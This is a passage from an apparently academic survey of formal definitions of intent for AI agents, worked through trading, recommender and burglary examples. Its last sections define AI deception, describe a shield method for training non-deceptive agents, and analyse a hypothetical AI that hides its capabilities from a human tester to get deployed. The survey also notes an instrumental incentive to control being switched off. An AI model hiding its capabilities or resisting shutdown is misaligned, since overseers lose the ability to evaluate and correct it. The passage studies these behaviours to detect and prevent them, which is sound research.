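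√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the delivery robot's last step succeeds with probability 0.8. We ask it either to turn left first and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or to turn right first and then succeed more than k times. If k is 7, turning right gives it a 68% chance of meeting the goal. If k is 8, turning left gives it a 62% chance. A competent robot therefore switches from right to left when k rises from 7 to 8. From its first turn under each goal, we can infer that the success rate is close to 0.8, without looking inside the robot or watching it make a delivery.

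Longer goals make the estimate more precise. For a robot that can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, the estimate of that 0.8 probability is off by at most about 0.06. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

Later work relaxed the assumptions of the original proof, which covered only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that do, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that good average performance is enough. Nayebi also examined goals that concern only what the agent can observe. A trading program, for example, sees orders and prices but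 not other traders' plans. Success at such goals requires a memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different prospects, though it does not reveal the hidden workings of the market. Such a memory would be enough for the program to foresee a fall in price, which it can observe.

"It was only model-free" is a poor defence against a charge of intent for an agent that meets these conditions, but many ordinary learners do not meet them. The garden robot has a single goal, and a policy for one goal contains little information about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show that if we start out knowing nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the best policy for one reward function gives us exactly n log m bits of information about it. The garden has five states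 with two actions in each, so the robot's policy contains 5 bits, one for the better action in each state. A full model of the garden would need 40 separate probabilities. We can infer from the policy that cutting across is better than taking the path, but not that cutting across means going through flowers.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents concerned only with the next state need no model. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned about rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of killing someone, the error for the robot with 101 sub-goals could be as large as 0.015, so its choices would be consistent with a belief that the action never kills. The theorem therefore cannot establish foresight for a robot in the distant assassin's position.

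An agent may also contain a model without using it. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. Similarly, reconstructing a map of a city from a taxi driver's routes does not show that the driver ever pictures the map. The method also recovers the real environment, whereas the legal question is about the agent's own picture of it. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's subjective model, including its mistakes, but this variant assumes that the agent has such a model and acts nearly consistently with it.

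Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of this kind gives the effects of interventions but not, in general, the answers to counterfactual questions about a particular occasion. Suppose a robot has two grippers, each of which holds the parcel half the time. The model contains both probabilities, but these don't determine whether the right gripper would have held the parcel on the day the left one dropped it. Foresight requires only knowing what each gripper might do, but definitions of intent that compare two actions in the same setting require the counterfactual answer.

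The bank's trading program has one goal, profit, so none of these theorems guarantees that it has a model of how other traders react. If it is a large network, an investigator could look for such a model with the method Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent. The investigator would first train a probe to find out whether the program's internal activity predicts a fall in price before it places a large sell order, then alter that prediction and see whether the program still places the order.

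## Counterfactual tests of what an agent aims at

Even if the trading program predicts that its sell orders will push the price down, it may not be aiming at the fall. Ashton offers another wording of the aim condition for agents that may not store values. Under it, an agent aims at a result X = x by performing an action if it would have chosen a different action had the original one been unable to produce X = x.

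The distant assassin would not fire if his rifle could not kill at that range, so he aims at the death. The insurance bomber would still plant his bomb if it could not hurt the passengers, so he does not aim at their deaths. The test also excludes welcome by-products, such as the commuter meeting her friend on the bus.

The test requires knowing only what the agent would choose, not its value function. An investigator could simulate a market in which large sell orders don't move the price and see whether the program still places them. But a frozen Q-learner that can't detect the difference will place them anyway, as in the devaluation test, so it will wrongly appear not to aim at the fall in price. Retraining it in the altered market solves this problem, but the investigator then learns what a differently trained program would do.

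### When either result would be enough

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the simple test can miss an obvious aim, but it gives the right answer in their example of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis values Rufus's death at 100, Sibella's at 0 and going to jail at −200. If the chance of jail is 10%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him, and abstaining is worth 0. If the bomb could not kill Rufus, planting it would be worth −20 and Louis would abstain. If it could not kill Sibella, he would plant it anyway. The test therefore implies that he aims only at Rufus's death.

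Now suppose that Louis wants both of them dead and that each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb is still worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If the bomb could not kill Rufus, planting it would be worth 50 − 20 = 30, which is better than abstaining. The same holds if it could not kill Sibella. The simple test therefore implies that Louis aims at neither death, although he planted the bomb to kill them both.

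In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) gives the insurance bomber two policies on the same plane. Either payout would be enough to make him plant the bomb, so under a counterfactual test he seems to intend neither. This is a serious defect in a legal test, because a trading program could avoid a finding of intent by profiting from the same manipulation in two markets.

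The philosopher Frances Kamm (2025) avoids the problem with a weaker test in *Intention and Genocide*. She asks whether the absence of the result would give the agent *some* reason not to act, or to switch to an act that did produce the result. Suppose a state plans to bomb enemy combatants, expecting to harm civilians as well, and then learns that the civilians will be safe. If this gives it a reason to choose another target of equal military value where civilians would be hurt, it intended to harm civilians, even if other reasons lead it to bomb the original target anyway. Louis likewise has some reason not to plant a bomb that can't kill Rufus, since its value to him falls from 80 to 30. By Kamm's test, he intends both deaths.

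Kamm acknowledges that a reason that doesn't change what the agent does is hard to detect without records of how the agent decided. A program's stored action values could serve as such a record. The greater difficulty is that the weaker test also counts welcome by-products as intended. The commuter would have slightly less reason to take the bus if her friend were on holiday, so the test implies that she intended to meet him.

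### Guaranteeing the result

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reverse the question. They ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the result were guaranteed anyway. They first define what it means to *intend to affect* one or more variables by an action, using the agent's own probabilities and utilities:

1. Calculate the expected utility of the action.
2. Choose a set of variables and fix each at the value the action would have given it. If chance is involved, do this separately in each setting.
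3. Calculate the expected utility of the alternatives with those variables fixed. The set passes if at least one alternative is now as good as the action.
4. Reject the set if a smaller set contained in it would also pass.

The agent intends to affect every variable in a set that survives. If EU is expected utility, a is the action, a′ is an alternative and O′ is the set of variables, step 3 requires that

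EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed at the values a would produce)

where the maximum is over the alternatives under consideration. For Louis, who values each death at 50, the only alternative is to abstain:

| Fixed in advance | Value of abstaining | Value of planting the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 |
| Rufus dies | 50 | 80 |
| Sibella dies | 50 | 80 |
| Both die | 100 | 80 |

Abstaining becomes at least as good only when both deaths are fixed, because Louis then gets everything he wanted without risking jail. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies. In the original story, where only Rufus's death is worth anything to him, fixing that death alone makes abstaining worth 100. The set containing both deaths would pass too, but step 4 rules it out because it is larger than necessary, so Louis does not intend to affect whether Sibella dies.

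Guaranteeing a result also corrects the opposite error, where the simple test finds an aim that isn't there. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) discusses Kamm's example of a host who gives a party to have fun. The host would not give the party if nobody helped clean up the big mess it will leave, but the guests will feel indebted and help. The host would not give the party if the guests would not feel indebted, so by the simple test the host aims to make them feel that way. Kamm replies that the host acts *because* they will feel indebted, not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

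Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition agrees with Kamm here. Suppose the fun is worth 10 and cleaning up alone is worth -15, but with the friends' help the party is worth 10. If the friends would feel indebted even without a party, staying in would still be worth 0, so the host would have no reason to cancel. If the host would have the fun anyway, staying in would be worth 10, as much as the party. The host therefore intends to affect only the fun.

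An honest trading program is in the host's position. It cancels 95 of its 100 orders because the price has moved, and earns 3 on each of the other five. If it could not cancel, and someone accepted every outdated order at a loss to the program of 1 each, placing an order would be worth 0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.8, and the program would stop trading. Under the simple test, it therefore aims to cancel, which would make it a spoofer. But it places orders to make the five sales. If it were guaranteed the same profit without placing orders, it would have no reason to place any.

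For such cases, Kamm proposes also checking whether the agent would take an easy and safe extra step to bring about the effect if it failed to occur. Liao replied to an earlier version of this idea with a counterexample. A guest's mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains a kind to which the enemy is deathly allergic. The guest passes the tray in order to kill him, but would try nothing else if the enemy decided not to eat any. The guest clearly intends the death, so an agent's unwillingness to do more does not prove that it did not intend the effect. Liao also doubts that the distinction between "because" and "in order to" matters morally. Someone who invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant, counting on him to insist on paying, takes advantage of him even if the purpose is to enjoy his company.

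One disadvantage of guaranteeing results is that some welcome by-products again count as intended. Suppose the garden robot earns 0.5 for scaring a pigeon when it cuts across the flower bed, so that the shortcut is worth 9.5 and the path 8.1. If the robot were guaranteed to reach the house just as early by the path, the path would be worth 9, which is still less than 9.5. Only a guarantee that also covers the pigeon makes the two equal. Under this definition, the robot therefore intends to affect whether the pigeon is scared, although it would have taken the shortcut without the pigeon. If the shortcut took extra effort that lowered its value by at least 0.5, the effect on the pigeon would no longer count as intended. The definition in effect tests whether the by-product would be worth the trouble once the main aim was secure. That is a reasonable test, but it differs from testing whether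 the by-product made a difference to the actual choice.

The definition also requires utilities for situations that cannot occur. Ashton asks how much the insurance bomber would value a payout for a plane that had not exploded. He intends the explosion if that payout is worth nothing to him, but need not if it is worth as much as an ordinary payout. A learning program's values for impossible combinations are no more reliable than the delivery robot's value for a delivery without the office bell.

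The number of possible sets of variables doubles with every variable added to the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the calculation to be intractable in general, but manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

### The choice of alternatives

Louis had only one alternative. When an agent has several, someone has to decide which to compare with the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the chosen alternatives the *reference set*. In their example, Daniel is a philanthropist who values every school and clinic he supports at 1 and pays 1 in overhead for either of two charity programmes.

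| | Schools | Clinics | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1, and it seems obvious that he intends to support both schools and clinics. Suppose the reference set contains both alternatives, programme 2 and doing nothing. If the five schools are guaranteed, programme 2 is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which beats programme 1's 8. If the four clinics are guaranteed instead, programme 2 is worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 and doing nothing is worth 4, so programme 1 is still best. Only the schools pass the test on their own, so it implies that Daniel intends to affect only the schools.

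If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither guarantee is enough on its own, because doing nothing is worth 5 with the schools guaranteed and 4 with the clinics guaranteed. With both guaranteed it is worth 9, so Daniel intends to affect both, even though nothing about him has changed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest comparing the action with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects. But this comparison can miss part of what an agent intends. In another of their examples, someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to this person's utility, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and making any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the person saves George. Compared with doing nothing, the rescuer intends only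 to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer intends to protect the shoes too, because saving those two would be worth 19 if the shoes were going to stay clean anyway. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the set to include what society regards as the moral choice.

They concede that intentions are "model dependent" and that people may disagree about the right model. This looks like a problem for criminal law, since a prosecutor and a defendant could each choose the reference set of policies that suited them. *Towards Responsible AI (2025)* does have this problem, because it counts a policy as showing evidence of intentional behaviour towards a result if the policy makes that result at least as likely as any other policy in the reference set does. A program that cancels 95% of its orders meets this standard if no policy in the set cancels more, but fails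 it if someone adds a policy that cancels them all.

Some of the dependence on the reference set is harmless, because different sets can be used to answer different questions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would pay the same and please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. The first comparison explains why he works at all and the second explains why he took this job, and both explanations can be true.

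The modeller would still have to exclude irrelevant alternatives even if we tested every available alternative separately and counted whatever the agent intends relative to any of them. This method gives the desired answers for Daniel and for the shoes. But the rescuer could also have burned down a shop. Compared with arson, saving George has the advantage that the shop survives, so by this method the rescuer intends to affect whether the shop burns down.

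For a particular offence, the law could specify in advance which alternative to compare the program's behaviour with. Suppose that the fall in price is worth 2 to the spoofing program and that having a bait order filled costs it 8. With a 5% chance that the order is filled, placing it and trying to cancel it is worth 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.6, as before. Compared with placing no order, the program intends to affect the price, because a guaranteed fall would be worth 2 without any order. It does not intend to affect cancellation, because cancelling an order it never placed would gain it nothing. Since the American offence depends on the intent to cancel, the better comparison is with placing the order and leaving it open until someone fills it, which is worth 2 − 8 = −6. If the order were guaranteed to be cancelled or filled just as it is under the program's actual policy, leaving it open would also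 be worth 1.6, so under this comparison the program intends to affect whether the order is cancelled.

The choice of variables raises a similar problem. Suppose studying for an exam has a value of −1 to a student. Good grades are worth 10 to her and lead to a job worth another 10, so studying is worth 19 overall. If the grades are guaranteed, the job follows, and not studying is worth 20. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, so under the test she intends to get the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If the accomplishment and the job are guaranteed without the grades, not studying is again worth 20, but guaranteeing only one of them is not enough. Under the test, she now intends to get the job too, although the new variable only separates the grades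 from what she values about them. This dependence is harder to defend than Daniel's, because both models are used to answer the same question about the same student.

### From affecting a variable to bringing about a value

A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else can cure the cancer. The operation is dangerous and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Intending to affect a variable is therefore not enough for direct intent, because direct intent concerns a particular result X = x.

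Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends to *bring about* a value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks its action might produce that value, and expects at least as much utility from that value as from any other the action might produce. The surgeon considers both death and a cure possible and prefers the cure, and so intends the cure even if it is unlikely.

The same step separates the two trading programs. When the alternative is leaving every order open, both programs intend to affect what happens to their orders, because the honest program also cancels orders to avoid losses. But the best outcome for a bait order is cancellation, which leaves the spoofing program with 2 instead of −6. The best outcome for an honest order is a sale at the current price, which is worth 3, while cancellation is worth 0. The spoofing program therefore intends to cancel, and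 the honest one intends to sell.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that "intends" can sound wrong for long shots. We would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win $5,000,000, and that a doctor whose operation has a 30% chance of bringing complete remission hopes to cure the patient. This resembles Duff's view of rolling a double six, but it concerns only usage. Their formal definition, like Ashton's, sets no minimum probability above zero.

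The requirement that the value be the best possible one causes more problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that the lottery player might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with a remission of ten years. Ashton calls the requirement "quite extreme", because a result can be good enough without being the best. By this definition, a burglar who opens a safe hoping for diamonds and takes the cash he finds would have intended only to get diamonds. Ward and colleagues also object that the best value may be one the agent cannot influence.

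### Comparing a definition with people's judgments

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed a related definition and compared its predictions with ordinary people's judgments. The definition uses an *influence diagram*, a network with nodes for the agent's decisions, the states of the world and the utilities. The first step is to find the agent's best policy and its best foreseen outcome, the one with the highest product of utility and probability. The agent intends the smallest set of nodes, at the values they have in that outcome, whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy.

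Like the simple test, this account removes results, but it can remove several at once. Louis would abstain if both deaths were removed but not if only one were, so he intends both. Ashton finds it unclear what removing a node means, and instead forbids each node in turn from taking its foreseen value. Because this checks only one node at a time, it brings back the original difficulty with Louis.

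Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants read stories in which a man called Hank diverts a runaway trolley from a main track to a side track, saving whoever is on the main track and killing whoever is on the side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. The stories used 11 combinations, and in each one at least one track held a single person. Participants answered yes or no to whether Hank's action was morally permissible, whether he threw the switch "in order to kill" those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank believed that all lives should be valued equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

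In every combination, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They were most likely to say he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. If he killed two strangers to save one, they tended to infer that he wanted the two dead, but if the one he saved was his brother, they inferred instead that he valued loved ones more.

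The model reproduces this reasoning by starting with assumptions about what people like Hank usually want and revising them based on what he does. The starting assumptions include that he probably doesn't want anyone dead and that, if he favours loved ones, his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three.

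This is good evidence that people infer intentions from what an agent would have to want for its action to make sense. It is weaker evidence for the definition, because the stories left out the hardest cases for counterfactual tests. Unlike Louis, Hank never had two sufficient reasons to kill, and his only alternative was to leave the switch alone, so the choice of reference set could not matter. Hank was also a person, though Ashton and Franklin mention their own then-unpublished experiments in which people ascribed intent to algorithms in much the same way.

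## Intent as the reason for choosing a policy

A surgeon who intends to affect whether a patient lives could be trying to cure the patient or to kill them. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the surgeon intends whichever outcome has the highest expected utility. This rule gives the wrong answer for a burglar who hopes for diamonds but takes cash. Ward and colleagues keep the idea of guaranteeing a result but don't require it to be the best one. On their account, an agent intends the results that give it a reason to choose its policy over another.

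### From one result to particular settings

Ward and colleagues begin with a rough definition, in which an agent intends a result of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same result. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without watering, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth.

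The next version allows for joint reasons, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do. It uses the smallest sets of results that would change the agent's choice if they were guaranteed whatever the agent did, and the agent intends every result in those sets. Suppose Alice gives to charity because the gift helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she would get one benefit anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4 and she would still give, but if she would get any two, keeping it would be worth 8 and she wouldn't give. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which comes with the gift but means nothing to her.

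The final version of the definition adds chance. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends them to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west in the others. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it enters the minefield, the spy gets the desired result but did not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone there whatever the spy did. The definition therefore has to specify settings as well as results, and leave out every setting that makes no difference.

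### The inequality

The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*, a causal model with chance, decision and utility variables and a probability for each setting. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and a policy maps that knowledge to a decision. A *contextual intervention* fixes a variable in some settings and keeps its usual equation in the others.

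Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from the reference set. To test whether the agent intentionally causes a result in a setting e, we look for a set of variables Y that includes the one in question, and choose settings for each variable in Y. The settings for the variable in question must include e. The agent intentionally causes the result if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value π would give it)

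and the inequality would fail if we removed any variable or any setting. When it holds, the fixed values account for the whole advantage of π over π̂. The requirement that nothing be removable, called *minimality*, excludes whatever contributes nothing to that advantage. The probabilities, equations and utilities are the agent's own, so Ward and colleagues call this *subjective* intention. They also offer a behavioural version for cases where nobody knows the agent's utilities.

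Consider a system that recommends videos and earns 1 if the user watches. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal chance, and the system knows which. The user watches anything that matches this preference, and addictive content always holds the user's attention. The system always shows addictive content, and we compare this with always showing comedy:

| Setting | Always addictive | Always comedy | Always comedy, with watching fixed in the drama setting |
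|---|---|---|---|
| User prefers comedy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User prefers drama | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Fixing watching in the drama setting alone closes the gap, because a user who prefers comedy watches the comedy anyway. The system therefore intentionally causes watching only when the user prefers drama, compared with always showing comedy, and only when the user prefers comedy, compared with always showing drama. If the reference set contains both alternatives, the system intentionally causes watching in both settings.

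Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and the app counts this as watching. There is a 40% chance the user prefers comedy, a 40% chance they prefer drama, and a 20% chance they are asleep. Showing addictive content still has an expected utility of 1, while always showing comedy has an expected utility of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If watching were guaranteed when the user prefers drama, comedy's expected utility would again rise to 1. Guaranteeing it when the user is asleep would change nothing, because the app already counts a sleeping user as watching whatever it shows. The system gets utility when the user sleeps, but it does not intentionally cause that watching.

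### Only what the agent can influence

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision is an actual cause, in the agent's own model, of everything it intentionally causes. The idea behind the proof is the same as in the sleeping user example. If the alternative policy leads to the same result in some setting, fixing the result there makes no difference, so the minimality condition excludes that setting. In the remaining settings, the alternative would have led to a different result. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause a result that would be the same under every policy.

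The proof relies on the but-for test without holding other variables fixed. This makes the definition stricter than actual causation when there is a backup cause. Suppose the spoofing program's sell orders push the price down, but in some settings a second program would otherwise have caused the same fall. The spoofing program is still an actual cause of the fall in those settings, as Suzy was of the broken bottle. But compared with placing no orders, it intentionally causes the fall only in the settings without a backup. The program may have been unable to distinguish the two kinds of setting when it placed its orders.

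A quicker test uses only the arrows in the model. An agent can intentionally cause a result only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to the result and on to its utility. The decision cannot affect the result without the first part of the path, and fixing the result cannot change any policy's utility without the second. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob doesn't care about the car, no arrow leads from it to his utility, so he did not intend to destroy it.

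This graphical test can rule out intent but cannot establish it. Ward and colleagues show that for any graph with such a path, there is some choice of equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the result. They construct one by making each variable on the path follow the one before it, so that the agent's utility depends on its decision only through the result. Under other equations on the same graph, the agent may not intend the result. For both the honest and the spoofing trading program, a path runs from placing an order through cancellation to profit, so we cannot distinguish them by the graph alone.

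The same path is the test for an *instrumental control incentive*, which Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced in *Agent Incentives* (2021). An optimal agent has this incentive over a variable if the agent's expected utility would change when that variable alone responded to a different decision. The definition is one way to make instrumental goals precise. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has an incentive to control whether anyone switches it off first.

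An agent can have this incentive without the corresponding intent. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and guilt about Alice's car costs him 2, so the fire is worth 8 and is his best option. If the garage burned but the car stayed as it would have been without a fire, he would get 10. He would benefit from controlling what happens to the car, so he has an instrumental control incentive over it. But if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth −2. That is still worse than the fire, so the car's destruction is not part of his reason for lighting the fire.

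### The trouble with the best outcome

The sleeping user also illustrates Ward and colleagues' two objections to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule for identifying the intended value. Suppose sleepers leave the app running all night, which is worth 2 to the system, while ordinary watching is worth 1. By that rule, the system intends to bring about all-night watching, because this is the best value the variable can take, even though the system has no way to put anyone to sleep. The rule also implies that the system doesn't intend ordinary watching, which was its only reason for showing addictive content.

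A modeller could avoid both results by using separate variables for sleeping and watching. But they would have to know in advance which outcomes to separate, whereas Ward and colleagues' definition separates them by setting.

It can also give a better answer for the burglar. Suppose the safe holds diamonds worth 30 with a 10% chance, cash worth 2 with a 50% chance, and otherwise nothing. If breaking in costs him 0.5, the burglary has an expected value of 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5. Staying home would be worth 3 if he were guaranteed the diamonds whenever the safe held them, and 1 if he were guaranteed the cash whenever it held cash. Only both guarantees together, worth 4, would make staying home at least as good as the burglary. He therefore intends to take diamonds if he finds diamonds and cash if he finds cash.

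The answer changes if the safe is harder to open. If breaking in takes 2 off the payoff, the burglary is worth only 2, and the diamonds alone are enough to match that. Minimality then removes the cash, so by the definition he does not take it intentionally, even when he puts it in his bag. But a harder break-in does not seem to make the theft of the cash any less intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same weakness, since a by-product no longer counts as intended once the agent's main aim alone would make acting worthwhile.

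Part of the difficulty comes from treating the whole burglary as one choice. When the burglar opens the safe and sees the cash, he can still walk away. If we test that later decision separately, he clearly intends to take the money. Ward and colleagues limit their definition to models with one decision and leave models with several to future work, but they note that one decision can represent the choice of a whole policy. This suits a trading program with a frozen policy, because the choice then covers both placing an order and later cancelling it. But the reason for choosing a policy may not be the reason for each step in it, and a court may need to know what the program intended by one particular order.

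### Failed attempts

Ashton requires that intent not depend on success. Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets this requirement because it uses the agent's subjective model. This works for the man who plants a fake bomb he believes is real, since the bomb explodes in his own model, but not for someone who knows he may fail and then fails.

Suppose the distant assassin has a 1% chance of hitting his target, values the death at 1,000 and loses 2 by firing. Firing is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If the target were certain to die anyway in the settings where the shot would hit, not firing would be worth 10. The assassin therefore intentionally causes the death in those settings. But in the settings where he misses, the target lives, and the formal definition covers only results that occur in the setting in question. The definition therefore can't establish the intent to kill that a charge of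 attempted murder requires.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this problem because, as Ashton notes, it does not require the intended outcome to occur. Ward and colleagues' definition can avoid it with a small addition, which says that an agent acts with intent to cause a result if it intentionally causes that result in at least one setting it considers possible. The assassin then intends the death whether he hits or misses. The spoofing program likewise intends the fall in price even if, unknown to it, a second program was ready to cause the same fall. The definition still excludes freak accidents such as the garden robot's blackout. The blackout gives the robot no reason to choose its route, so the minimality condition rules out the blackout in every setting.

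### Whose utility, and compared with what?

The inequality also depends on the agent's own utilities, and the reward used in training may be a poor substitute for them. The CoinRun agent learned to ignore the coin it was rewarded for reaching, so its training reward would imply an aim it never acquired. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) cites the 2024 definition as an example of a *dispositionalist* theory, on which what a system intends depends on how it is disposed to act. That description fits the behavioural version better than the subjective version, which requires an investigator to determine the agent's beliefs and utilities.

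A further problem arises when an agent chooses badly. Suppose spoofing is worth 1.6 per order to the trading program, while honest trading would be worth 2 but the program never found it in training. Honest trading is then better even if no result is guaranteed, so no result can explain why the program preferred spoofing to it. When spoofing is compared with placing no orders, the program still intends to push the price down. But if the reference set contained only honest trading, the program would count as intending nothing, just because it had learned badly. An investigator can avoid this by using the program's own estimates of what each policy is worth, provided that they rank the policies in the order it would choose them.

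Even a perfect optimiser can have several best policies. The recommender could follow a helpful policy, showing comedy to users who prefer comedy and drama to those who prefer drama. In the original example without sleepers, this policy is worth 1, the same as showing addictive content. A system that shows addictive content therefore intends nothing relative to the helpful policy, because nothing has to change to make the two policies equally good. If addictive content kept people watching a little longer and was worth 1.1, the system would intend the extra watching. For a regulator concerned about manipulation, the helpful policy is therefore a more revealing comparison than always showing comedy.

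As worded, Ward and colleagues' definition appears to test one alternative at a time, so adding the helpful policy to the reference set does not remove the intent they find when they compare addictive content with comedy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition instead uses the best alternative in the set for comparison, so adding the helpful policy would leave the recommender with no intentions at all. Testing alternatives separately avoids that result but again admits irrelevant ones, such as the arson that made a rescuer seem to intend to protect a shop.

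### Deception as an intended effect

The most developed use of this account of intent is in defining deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from related work by Ward and others. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

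Here, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Their first example is a war game. The signaller has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Its best policy is always to defend, and the target's best response is to attack only if the signaller retreats. An honest signaller would retreat when weak.

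| Signaller's policy | Strong | Weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack fixed when weak | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the target were guaranteed not to attack a weak signaller, honesty would be better than bluffing, so the weak signaller intends to prevent the attack. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, which is false. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. A weak signaller therefore deceives the target.

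These conditions have a gap because they require the signaller to intend the target's decision but don't require the signaller to intend the false belief. Suppose a customer wrongly expects rain because of an old forecast, and a shopkeeper who knows the new forecast offers a discount to sell the customer an umbrella. The shopkeeper intends the purchase, the customer would not buy without the false belief, and the shopkeeper doesn't share it. All three conditions hold, although the shopkeeper only took advantage of the mistake, which may be wrong but is different from causing it. In the later work on personhood, Ward says that deception involves an intention to cause false beliefs. Adding that requirement would exclude the shopkeeper if the model includes a variable for the customer's belief.

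Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that do not deceive. Their algorithm, a *shield*, starts from a policy known to be safe and tests each better policy for deception in every setting before allowing it. They compared it with a method that removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy. In a second game, the signaller could earn a reward only by influencing the target's guess at a number. A correct guess earned a reward, but occasionally a particular wrong guess would earn a larger one. Removing all influence left the signaller unable to learn anything useful, while the shield again found the best honest policy. The games had only one step, and checking every setting may be impossible in larger games.

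Deception can also fail because the deceiver misunderstands the situation. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends influence diagrams to agents with different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs. In its example, an AI system has a 10% chance of being highly capable, and gets 1 if a human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The system thinks the human cannot see its capabilities and will deploy it only if they seem low. In fact, the human can see them and is testing its honesty.

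Foxabbott and colleagues do not define intent, but Ward and colleagues' inequality can be applied directly to the system's own model. In that model, always appearing weak is worth 1, while honesty is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Guaranteeing deployment in the high-capability setting raises the value of honesty to 1, equal to that of always appearing weak. A highly capable system that hides its abilities therefore intends to get itself deployed, even though the human sees through the deception and refuses to deploy it. Using the subjective model gives the correct result for this failed attempt because the system is mistaken about the game, rather than unlucky.

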